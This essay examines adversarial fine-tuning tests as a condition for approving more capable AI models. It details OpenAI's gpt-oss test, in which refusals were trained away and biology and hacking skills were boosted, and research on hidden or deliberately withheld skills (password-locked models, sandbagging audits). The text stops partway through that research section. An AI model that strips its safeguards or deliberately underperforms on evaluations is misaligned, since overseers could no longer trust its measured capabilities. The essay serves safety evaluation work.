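# Adversarial fine-tuning tests as a condition for approving more capable AI models

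## What is an adversarial fine-tuning test, and what would it decide?

In an adversarial fine-tuning test, testers take a finished AI model, train it further as an attacker would, and then measure how good it has become at something dangerous, such as helping with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss in 2025, and the result contributed to its decision to let anyone download the model.

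Governments could also use the test for decisions beyond a single release. Suppose they have halted the training of more capable AI models and want to let it resume in steps. Before each step, evaluators would fine-tune the newest model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They would approve training a more capable one only if the fine-tuned version stayed below an agreed level of danger. Whether this is a sensible condition depends on what the test can measure.

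### Weights, training and release

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is essentially a list of numbers called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions or more. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

Developers train a model's weights in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text and picks up most of its knowledge. Post-training covers all later training and turns the model into an assistant. Much of it now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples or tasks, and anyone with the weights and some computing power can do it.

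In refusal training, which is one part of post-training, the developer gives the model harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. This training is fragile because it changes how the model responds but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that attackers have repeatedly undone state-of-the-art safety training within dozens of fine-tuning steps. Defences built to survive tampering last for several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. They write that with enough data and training, an attacker can undo the safeguards of any model.

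How much this matters depends on who has the weights. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps them and sells access through its own service, where it can filter requests, ban users and withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI call such releases one-directional in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), because a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are out. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI reverted an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss, an open-weight model that was being downloaded more than three million times a month.

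### Why testing the released model can mislead

Evaluators usually measure dangerous skills with sets of questions or tasks. A model that refuses to answer gets the same score, zero, as one that doesn't know the answer. For example, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave gpt-oss a set of long-form biology questions called Gryphon Free Response. The version meant for release scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. After further training, the same model scored above human experts.

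Some of that rise was new skill, since the testers had also trained the model in biology. The zero was also unusual, because only this one of the OpenAI team's four biology benchmarks provoked many refusals. The others contain questions about benign laboratory work that requires the same knowledge. An evaluator can therefore partly avoid the problem of refusals by using innocent questions, but they measure dangerous ability only indirectly.

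There is a further reason to distrust the released version's score if approval depends on it. A developer could pass by training the model to refuse more firmly, without making it less capable for someone who removes the refusals. Casper and colleagues warn of this incentive when they note that most assessments of open-weight models leave out tampering.

Testers therefore train the model themselves, in two ways. The first, anti-refusal training, rewards the model for complying with harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues used it to bring refusals close to zero while keeping the model's performance on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Developers call the result a helpful-only model, and make such versions of their own closed models for internal testing. In the second, testers collect tasks in a dangerous domain, such as biology or hacking, and reward the model for succeeding at them,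 so that it gets better at the work as well as more willing to do it.

The two scores are worth keeping separate. If a model becomes dangerous once it stops refusing, almost anyone who can fine-tune it poses a threat, but far fewer people do if it becomes dangerous only after months of work with expert data. The boundary between these cases is not perfectly sharp because, as Wallace and colleagues point out, someone who trains a model for legitimate biology or security work could raise its harmful skills as a by-product.

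Both kinds of training are forms of elicitation, which means getting a model to show the full extent of a skill. Other forms do not change the weights. An evaluator can word a request to get past the model's refusals (a jailbreak), or ask many times and keep the answers that are not refusals. The evaluator can also give the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and software that lets it plan, act and retry. A serious test combines these methods with training, because an attacker would. More effort does not always help. For example, when the OpenAI team had several copies of gpt-oss answer the same biology question and took the most common answer, scores did not improve on either of the two benchmarks they tried.

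### Worst-case capability and why tests underestimate it

What an approving body would like to know is the worst an attacker could do with the model. Call the model M and the attacker's budget B, where the budget covers money, computing power, data and expertise. Let s be the score on some test of dangerous skill. The worst-case capability is then

C∗(M, B) = max { s(m(M)) : cost(m) ≤ B },

where m runs over every possible modification of the model, including fine-tuning, other edits to the weights, and any prompts and tools the attacker adds. In words, it is the highest score that anyone could reach by changing M at a cost of at most B.

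A result means little without a stated budget, because the budget is part of the definition. A larger budget can only raise C∗ or leave it unchanged, since the attacker can still do everything a smaller budget allowed. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to gather specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They also assumed that this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Some such limit is necessary because an attacker rich enough to train an equally good model doesn't need M, and C∗ then no longer helps decide whether to release or approve M.

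No test can compute C∗ directly. Testers try some finite set of modifications within the budget and report the best score they find. Write that score as Ĉ. A maximum over some of the options cannot exceed the maximum over all of them, so

Ĉ ≤ C∗(M, B).

The test gives a lower bound on what a model could be made to do, and we can't tell from the test how far the true limit is above it. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive. Even ordinary fine-tuning has many settings, and the choice of training data alone can change the outcome a great deal. Attackers can also use other methods, such as merging two models or pruning parts of one, and safeguards that withstand one attack often fail against another. The OpenAI team relied mainly on reinforcement learning and only briefly examined training on worked examples, for hacking. They also did not fine-tune the rival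 open-weight models they compared with gpt-oss, and they acknowledge that this understates what those models could do.

Let D be the danger threshold. If Ĉ reaches D, the inequality implies that C∗ does too, and the model fails. If Ĉ stays below D, the model passes, but C∗ could still be on either side of D. A pass is therefore evidence of safety only in proportion to how hard and how cleverly the testers tried.

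Even a failing result can mislead, because scores are noisy and the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate the model's ability. A model can also learn the style of a test without gaining the skill the test is meant to measure. Testers guard against this by setting some tasks aside. Wallace and colleagues kept their professional-level hacking challenges out of training and used them only for the final measurement.

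The gap widens over time because the weights stay fixed once they are public, while more ways to modify them become known and computing gets cheaper. An attacker can therefore do more with the same budget each year. By one estimate, the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. Assuming fine-tuning follows the same trend, an attacker could do as much with $1 million two years after the test as with $9 million on the day of the test.

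### The halt and the gate

Making approval depend on this test presupposes a halt on more capable models, and several groups have drafted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty text, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that expects AI far beyond human ability to cause human extinction unless its makers first learn to control it. The treaty measures training runs by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, they take. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to open their code and data to an international technical body and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The larger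 of the two gpt-oss models, which is the one OpenAI tested, took roughly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so it would have been over the limit.

*Taking control* (2023) has a similar structure, with two thresholds. Development would stop above a "moratorium threshold", with a possible exception for one secure multinational laboratory, and a regulator would review each project above a lower "danger threshold". Both thresholds are amounts of computing power. Most proposals of this type also define their limits that way, according to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

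Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they see no way to predict a new model's abilities with confidence before training it, so they use computing power as a stand-in. A fine-tuning test would add a measurement of ability before each increase in the computing ceiling. If the ceiling on training runs is F₁, a developer trains a model up to that ceiling and gives a copy to the evaluators, who fine-tune it within the assumed attacker budget. If their best score stays below D, the ceiling rises to F₂ and the process repeats. Otherwise, the ceiling stays where it is.

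The test relies on an awkward inference, because evaluators test one model and approve another that does not exist yet. Even if a model passes comfortably at F₁, its successor at F₂ could be dangerous from the start. A small step from F₁ to F₂ would help, as would a threshold set well below real danger. The decision rule would have to specify how small the step and how low the threshold should be.

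The treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has no such stepwise process. It would lift its restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving AI control problems, strong protection against misuse was in place, and other conditions, still open to debate, were met. The draft counts fine-tuning as training and limits it accordingly. It also lets the technical body demand a copy of any model from a monitored run and test it however the body chooses. That power would allow an adversarial fine-tuning test, but the draft does not require one.

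A thorough test might exceed the draft's own limit on post-training, which Scher and colleagues set at 10²³ FLOP. By their figures, a run of that size takes about 28,000 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip, and costs about $85,000, assuming $3 an hour. That is far less than the seven-figure budget in the gpt-oss test. The comparison is rough because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than their figures assume. Still, evaluators with a seven-figure budget would probably need the draft's exemption for safety evaluations.

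No halt on developing more capable AI is in force, so there is no approval test for ending one. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not exist. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. Two months later Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed the call. China's foreign ministry accused American organisations of fearmongering and said the country had no plans to slow down. By November, Amodei was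 proposing principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

Progress so far has been voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they will take in independent evaluators, and OpenAI has said it will give them access like that of employees. That level of access might be enough to run a fine-tuning test, though White mentions no plan for one.

Three disputes must be resolved before the test could become a workable condition for approval. The first is over cost. Casper and colleagues note that a single tampering attack may take minutes and tens of dollars, whereas the OpenAI team imagined an attacker spending millions, and a test strict enough to delay a national AI programme could need scarce specialists as well as chips. The second is over what the result shows about later misuse, since C∗ describes what attackers could do with a model, not how many will try or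 whether the model is what they lack. The third and sharpest is over whether the test matters for models with closed weights. Outsiders cannot retrain a model that never leaves the developer's servers, but thieves can steal weights, companies can decide to publish them, and some developers sell fine-tuning through their own services, which researchers have already used to get harmful behaviour out of closed models.

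## What did OpenAI's test of gpt-oss do and find?

OpenAI summarised the test in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) when it released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the test, give the details. They call the procedure malicious fine-tuning (MFT) and applied it to the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has 117 billion weights.

OpenAI tested whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also tested whether releasing gpt-oss would add to the dangerous biological capabilities already available from other open-weight models. The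 company concluded that fine-tuned gpt-oss stayed below High and did not significantly advance what open models could do.

### How the team trained the model

The team assumed a skilled attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. They trained gpt-oss with the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, an advantage most real attackers would lack. Because gpt-oss had already gone through a great deal of reinforcement learning before release, they did not expect a dramatic general improvement and looked for gains in particular dangerous skills.

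The team first made an anti-refusal version of the model and reported its scores separately. For biology, they then trained the model on relevant tasks while it searched the web, because OpenAI had previously found that browsing raises scores on biological risk tests. They also found in early experiments that the model fell furthest short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they gave it extra practice at that. Assembling some of the training material took more expertise than a novice would have.

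For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises at high-school, college and unclassified levels. In these exercises, a participant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system and retrieves a hidden string of text, the flag, which proves that the break-in worked. They are convenient for reinforcement learning because software can check the flag. The model had a command line, standard hacking tools and a web browser. The team blocked websites that contained solutions and saw no cases of the model using the browser to cheat.

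### What happened in biology

The team measured biological skill mainly with four benchmarks:

- Biorisk Tacit Knowledge has multiple-choice questions about things that people usually learn only by working in the field.
- Gryphon Free Response asks for long written answers about five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release.
- ProtocolQA describes a published laboratory procedure with an error in it and the failed result, and asks how to fix it. OpenAI used 108 questions with short written answers.
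- TroubleshootingBench does the same with procedures that scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work and that are not online.

The table gives the percentage scores that Wallace and colleagues report, with the human baselines in the last row. DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking are open-weight models from Chinese developers, and OpenAI o3 is closed-weight.

| Model | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting-Bench |
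|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before fine-tuning | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss, anti-refusal | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| gpt-oss, anti-refusal and browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| gpt-oss, anti-refusal, browsing and biology data | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
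| OpenAI o3, anti-refusal and browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The human baselines do not all measure the same thing. On Tacit Knowledge, 80% is the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and every model in the table beat that. Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% on ProtocolQA as an 80th-percentile score, but OpenAI calls it a consensus score in the model card and gives a median of 42% for the 19 scientists who took the test. The TroubleshootingBench figure is the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts.

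Compared with these baselines, gpt-oss did well on written knowledge and badly on troubleshooting experiments. On Gryphon, the fully trained version scored more than three times as high as experts, but the three rival open models did about as well without any fine-tuning, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes between strong models. The wide gap over PhD-level experts may also partly reflect a scoring guide that rewards long, complete answers, which language models produce easily. On ProtocolQA, the trained model scored barely half of the 54% baseline despite the extra practice, and on TroubleshootingBench it scored about 11 points below the baseline.

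Almost all of the improvement came from the cheaper steps, removing refusals and adding browsing. Removing refusals raised the Gryphon score from zero to 62.5, about seven-eighths of its final value. Adding browsing accounted for nearly all of the rise on Tacit Knowledge. The specialised biology data then added only 0.3 points on Tacit Knowledge, 1.1 on TroubleshootingBench, 2.6 on ProtocolQA and 4.6 on Gryphon. An attacker who could only remove the refusals and connect the model to the web would therefore have achieved most of the improvement that the well-funded attacker did. Most of the dangerous knowledge was already in gpt-oss, at least as these benchmarks measure it.

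The trained gpt-oss scored within about a point of o3 on Tacit Knowledge and Gryphon, but 6.5 points behind it on TroubleshootingBench and 11 points behind on ProtocolQA. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge, but their chart shows o3 ahead by 1.2 points, and OpenAI also ranks o3 first on that benchmark. Either way, the difference is too small to affect the argument.

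Fine-tuned gpt-oss was roughly level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge and within the margin of error of all three other open models on Gryphon. On ProtocolQA, it was 4.4 points ahead of DeepSeek, its nearest open rival. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss had a statistically significant lead even before fine-tuning. In the model card, OpenAI says that existing open models come close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most evaluations. Of the four benchmarks in the table, this is clearly true of Tacit Knowledge and Gryphon, arguable for ProtocolQA and untrue of TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues more carefully write that the release may add a small amount of new biological capability.

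SecureBio, an outside non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, also tested the fine-tuned model. It ran four automated tests covering work with human pathogens, basic molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting, and knowledge that only a few specialists have. On average, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio also gave the model longer design and screening tasks and had people probe it by hand. Overall, SecureBio placed fine-tuned gpt-oss above DeepSeek R1 but below o3 in reliability and depth.

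SecureBio finished its work before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out. OpenAI then did its own comparison and found both models competitive with the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss. The answer to whether gpt-oss advanced the public state of the art therefore changed during the test because other companies released models, not because gpt-oss had become safer.

### What halving the biology data did

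OpenAI had also tried to limit gpt-oss's biology skills during pre-training. It filtered out harmful material, especially on hazardous biology, and cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. If the cut had worked as a safeguard, gpt-oss should have done worse at biology than a similar model trained on the full datasets.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which performs similarly on general tests of science and mathematics but did not have its biology data reduced in the same way. They gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training as gpt-oss and tested both models on biology. gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict, so they detected no substantial effect from halving the data.

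The team takes some reassurance from this, reasoning that if removing half of the data did little harm to the model's performance, an attacker might not gain much by putting it back. That is plausible for the material they cut in half, but it does not follow for documents that the filter removed completely, and the team lists extra pre-training on those documents as something that might have raised the scores. The comparison is also between two models that may differ in many other ways. A proper experiment would train the same model twice, with and without the data.

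### What happened in hacking

Training on hacking exercises improved the model very little. On the professional-level exercises, which the team had kept out of training, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, a difference within the margin of error. It still scored 3 percentage points below o3. An exercise counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts.

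The team also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, which are harder than single exercises because the model has to plan an operation and chain several steps together. In one, it must move between the machines of an online shop and exploit a series of weaknesses. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues expect that a human professional could solve all five. The wording of their paper implies some successes with hints, but OpenAI states in the model card that no model solved any scenario even with hints.

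A score of zero shows that a model is not good at a task, but it doesn't measure how close the model is to being able to do it. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation. Thirty failures out of 30 on a single network are statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9.5% per trial. An attacker with that success rate who tried 12 times would get in about 70% of the time. Such a high rate is much less likely given that the model failed on all five networks, four of which were easy. Still, evaluators who rely on a benchmark where every model scores zero could get little warning before scores start to rise.

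The team then tried other ways to improve the model's performance. They trained it on successful solutions by a stronger OpenAI model and had it generate several possible next steps and choose the best. No extra method added more than four points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

They also asked how far plain persistence would take an attacker. Suppose that a model has a chance p of solving an exercise on each attempt. If the attempts were independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice a model tends to fail the same way repeatedly, so later attempts are worth less. Wallace and colleagues allow for this with a second parameter, α:

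pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)).

OpenAI fitted a curve to the measured pass@k scores, where pass@k is the percentage of exercises solved within k attempts. From this curve, it estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional exercises. The curve treats k attempts as equivalent to k^α independent ones, so if α were 0.5, 367 attempts would be worth only about 19 independent ones. OpenAI calls the estimate naive, and it depends on the curve keeping its shape at larger numbers of attempts.

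An attacker would probably be detected long before making 367 attempts on a live system, but could fail hundreds of times unnoticed while searching open-source code for weaknesses on their own computers. Wallace and colleagues accept that a well-resourced attacker might do this. An attacker with a seven-figure budget could presumably afford that many attempts. For an offline attack like this, the score after 12 attempts is well below the worst case.

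Training helped much less with hacking than with biology. The team's explanation is that the two things that had raised the biology scores, removing refusals and browsing the web, were of no use here. gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, and it made little use of the web. Even after training with a browser, it did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

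The model's main limitation was its general competence. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints and gave up on promising approaches too early. gpt-oss had already had extensive training in this kind of long, independent work, so the team was not surprised that 264 more exercises made little difference. This explanation of gpt-oss's performance seems right to me, but it raises a problem for stepwise approval. If general competence is the bottleneck, a successor with better general training could become much more dangerous at hacking without being taught anything new about hacking, so a poor result for one model would be weak evidence about the next.

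### Does the conclusion follow?

OpenAI inferred that gpt-oss was below the High threshold by comparing it with o3. The company had already judged o3 to be below High, and fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3 overall. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and agreed that gpt-oss had not reached High in either domain.

If OpenAI had misjudged o3, the error would carry over to its assessment of gpt-oss. The risk is small in cybersecurity, where OpenAI placed even its most capable released models well below High. The margin was smaller in biology. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and reviewed the test's method, describes o3 as close to the threshold, and in July 2025 OpenAI began treating another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

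The test conditions favoured gpt-oss, which makes the result more convincing. OpenAI had given gpt-oss extra biology training but had only removed o3's refusals. gpt-oss still scored clearly lower than o3 on the two benchmarks about repairing experiments.

Those two benchmarks matter a great deal because they are the ones on which both models score below the experts. The ProtocolQA result is fairly secure. With 108 questions, chance in the choice of questions would typically shift a score by about 4 points, and gpt-oss scored 26 points below the higher baseline and 14 below the median expert. The TroubleshootingBench result is less certain because the comparison with experts used 52 questions, for which the typical error is about 6 points, and a baseline from only 12 people. Neither benchmark directly measures how much a novice could achieve with the model's help, which is what the threshold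 is about.

An approval test for more capable models could not use the same argument. OpenAI already considered o3, a stronger model, acceptable, so it only had to show that gpt-oss was no worse. A model being tested for approval would normally be the most capable one so far, so evaluators would have to compare it directly with the danger threshold, which is harder.

The claim that gpt-oss added little to existing open models has a different weakness, which is that the team did not fine-tune the other models and mostly tested them without browsing. This makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, which strengthens the case that its marginal risk was small. But if fine-tuning would also have made the other models more dangerous, the worst-case capability already available to the public was higher than the table shows, and nobody had measured it.

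Marginal risk can also mislead when developers apply it to one release after another. Each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so each release looks acceptable, until the public has access to a model that no developer would have released in one step. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well. Their warning is especially relevant if development resumes in small steps after a halt.

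Most of the other limitations that the team lists point towards underestimation:

- The training sets were small and left gaps. The hacking exercises had plenty of cryptography, for instance, but no previously unknown flaws in real software.
- The software around the model was simple. Other researchers have got better results by dividing a hacking task among several cooperating copies of a model.
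- The team did not try further pre-training, which might have supplied biological knowledge that reinforcement learning cannot.

Other features of the test may have made it overstate what attackers could achieve. OpenAI's training software is probably better than what most attackers could use, and the team trained the model on tasks resembling the benchmarks, which can inflate its scores. For some features, the direction of the error is unclear. The margins of error were several points wide, particularly in hacking, so the test could have missed a modest real gain. Scores on harmless stand-in questions could also overstate or understate the model's ability to do dangerous work.

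The scores also don't measure how practical a model is to use, including what Wallace and colleagues give as examples: how easy it is to run and its tendency to make things up. gpt-oss fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which makes it more accessible than its scores alone would indicate. But OpenAI reports that, without browsing, it gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions on one test of short factual answers. A novice following its instructions in a laboratory would have trouble telling which parts were wrong.

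The largest gap in the test is AI self-improvement, the third area in OpenAI's framework. A model rates High in this area if it is roughly as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. The team ran the usual benchmarks on the released version and the anti-refusal version, and both fell clearly short. They did not fine-tune the model to raise these skills, because they thought it was far from the threshold and unlikely to gain much from a little more training. That was reasonable for deciding whether to publish gpt-oss in 2025. But such fine-tuning would be strange to leave out of a test used to control the development of more capable AI, since a model that speeds up AI research directly affects what might be developed next.

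I think the test gives good evidence that someone with a budget like the one assumed was unlikely to turn gpt-oss into a better biological or hacking assistant than o3 using these methods. The further claim that the fine-tuned model falls below the level of serious danger depends on OpenAI's judgement of where that level lies.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before completing the test. They received an early draft of the paper, non-public details about the training data and a one-hour session with the team. The results they saw at that stage came from OpenAI's earlier trial of the procedure on o4-mini. METR reviewed the plan for testing gpt-oss and later read the published paper, but did not run the test itself.

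OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the fine-tuning or the evaluations, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data the company could obtain. This excluded slow work such as a laboratory study with novices. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model, or what might happen if someone with more resources than the assumed attacker retrained it. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. The start-up intends no harm, but a later attacker would start from a more capable model than the one OpenAI tested.

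METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI says it fully implemented five of the six. Some of these changed the test itself. OpenAI added the training on faulty laboratory procedures, and it reran all the models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA after the earlier version had overestimated their performance. It also stated its assumptions about the attacker, separated failures caused by refusal from failures of ability, and showed how scores changed when models used more computing at test time.

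The sixth recommendation was to publish clear criteria for calling a model High, which OpenAI had not done. OpenAI first said that it decides through a holistic process that considers evaluation results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had registered internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share or explain them, or describe how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore check whether gpt-oss scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA, but they cannot check what score would have stopped the release.

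Letting a developer set its own secret threshold is a more serious problem for an approval process than any of the technical limitations, because the developer can move the threshold after seeing the result, even with good intentions. METR suggests that developers should ideally publish their thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. Since new benchmarks make this difficult, it suggests as a compromise that developers update their thresholds regularly but share them with the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them.

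METR reviewed the work under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its report before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference in its discussion of the thresholds to differences between an early draft of the paper and the published version. OpenAI asked for this because it treats unpublished drafts as confidential, which is a normal commercial position. METR says its conclusions did not change, but readers cannot judge how much the removed detail mattered.

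It is also unclear how many of METR's 17 recommendations OpenAI adopted. METR writes that the model card indicates nine, but the totals in METR's own table add up to eight: five of seven on fine-tuning and related methods, two of six on additional evaluations, none of one on safeguards and one of three requests for information. The figure of nine out of 17 does not appear in the card's text. OpenAI reports there that it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent.

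The counts most likely differ by one because OpenAI lists the disputed recommendation on criteria as implemented, while METR counts it as only partly addressed. If so, they agree about the other eight. The largest group of proposals that OpenAI did not adopt was for additional evaluations, where it adopted two of METR's six.

Reviewers also disagreed on some points. One recommendation marked as urgent was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it represents real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it captured something the other benchmarks missed. METR had paid special attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four earlier biology evaluations on which o3 had not beaten the experts. If OpenAI had removed it without a replacement, o3 would have passed the expert baseline on the other three, and its rating below High would have been much harder to explain.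 TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI introduced with this test, now gives a second reason for a rating below High.

### Later tests

Wallace and colleagues report the same findings in the version of the paper for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, but describe the role of those findings slightly differently. In the original abstract, they write that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the later one, they write that the results led them to believe the net new harm from release was limited. In both, they offer the method as guidance for other developers' open-weight releases.

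Making a helpful-only version of a model, which was part of the method, was already routine at OpenAI, which had done so for other models, including ChatGPT Agent. The trial on o4-mini shows that OpenAI could also run malicious fine-tuning on a model whose weights it had no plans to publish. Outside groups have also continued to test OpenAI's models without safeguards. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how scientists at SecureBio, a non-profit, tested a "railfree" variant of a newer OpenAI model before release to see how it handled biological questions with both peaceful and harmful uses. That model beat every human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks.

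Testing a variant without safeguards corresponds to the first half of the gpt-oss procedure. To repeat the whole procedure, testers would also have to train the model further in a dangerous field, and the use of such a variant is not evidence that they did. It is unclear whether OpenAI or another developer has put a later open-weight release through both halves.

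## Can fine-tuning find hidden skills and restore removed ones?

gpt-oss already had most of the biological knowledge that OpenAI tested for. The next model might be different. When a model does badly at a dangerous task, it may have the skill and refuse to use it. It may have the skill and not show it, because of quirks in its training, clumsy prompting by the testers or, conceivably, because it is underperforming on purpose. Or it may never have learned the skill at all. An approving body needs the test to expose the skill in the first two cases. In the third, it needs to know how much an attacker would have to spend to teach it.

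### Why the cost should differ

If a model hides a skill or refuses to use it, the knowledge is still in its weights, so fine-tuning only has to change the conditions under which the model uses it. A few examples may be enough because they all push the weights in the same direction, towards answering as well as the model can.

If the model never learned the skill, the attacker needs examples that cover the whole subject and enough training for the model to learn it. This should take nearly as much effort as teaching the subject the first time, but far less than building a model from nothing, because the attacker starts with a model that can already read, reason and write code.

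Testers can use how quickly a model's score rises to judge whether fine-tuning is revealing a skill or teaching it. Suppose they fine-tune a model on ten questions and then test it on a thousand different ones. If the score jumps, the ten questions can't have contained the thousand answers, so that knowledge must already have been in the model. If the score rises slowly as they add data, they are probably teaching it. In biology, gpt-oss's score jumped when the team removed its refusals and then rose slowly. The method is less reliable for hacking, where one technique works on many targets, so a few good examples could teach a general skill.

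A simple measure of success is the share of the hidden skill that fine-tuning recovers:

R = (score after fine-tuning − score before) / (true ability − score before).

R is 0 if the training recovered nothing and 1 if it recovered everything. Testers can't calculate R in a real test because nobody knows the model's true ability. Researchers have therefore built models with hidden skills of known size to measure how much various methods recover.

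### Hidden skills of known size

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) studied models that performed at full strength only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise behaved like a much weaker model. The researchers could measure the models' full ability with the password, then try to recover that ability without the password.

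A few high-quality worked examples were often enough to recover a hidden skill completely. Training on one hidden skill also tended to bring back others, including some behind different passwords, so testers might be able to unlock a dangerous skill by training on harmless tasks. But the same researchers had hidden all the skills in similar ways, and a real model's weaknesses may not be connected in this way.

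The method became less reliable when good examples were unavailable. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score the model's attempts, still often worked, but it can reward a success only after the model has produced one. Suppose a model that is hiding a skill solves a task once in 10,000 attempts. In 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10%, so most training runs of that length would have nothing to reward. Every model scored zero on the simulated networks in the gpt-oss test, so those networks would have been useless for this kind of training.

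Good examples are also hardest to find where they would matter most. If a model's hidden ability exceeds that of human experts, no expert can write a demonstration at the right level. Greenblatt and colleagues identify this as the likely weakness. Given SecureBio's results, it is already a practical problem in biology.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with methods that need fewer resources. They tested password-locked models and a second type designed to be harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, careful prompting recovered the true ability of both types, but steering (adjusting the model's internal signals while it runs) did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the skill of the harder type. Combining methods helped, but the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access to do it.

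Dangerous work looks more like writing a program than picking one of four answers, so an evaluator who validated a prompting method on multiple-choice questions could trust it too much.

In both of these studies, the testers knew there was something to find. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, removed that advantage in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged (performed below their ability on an evaluation), and another team tried to work out which ones did.

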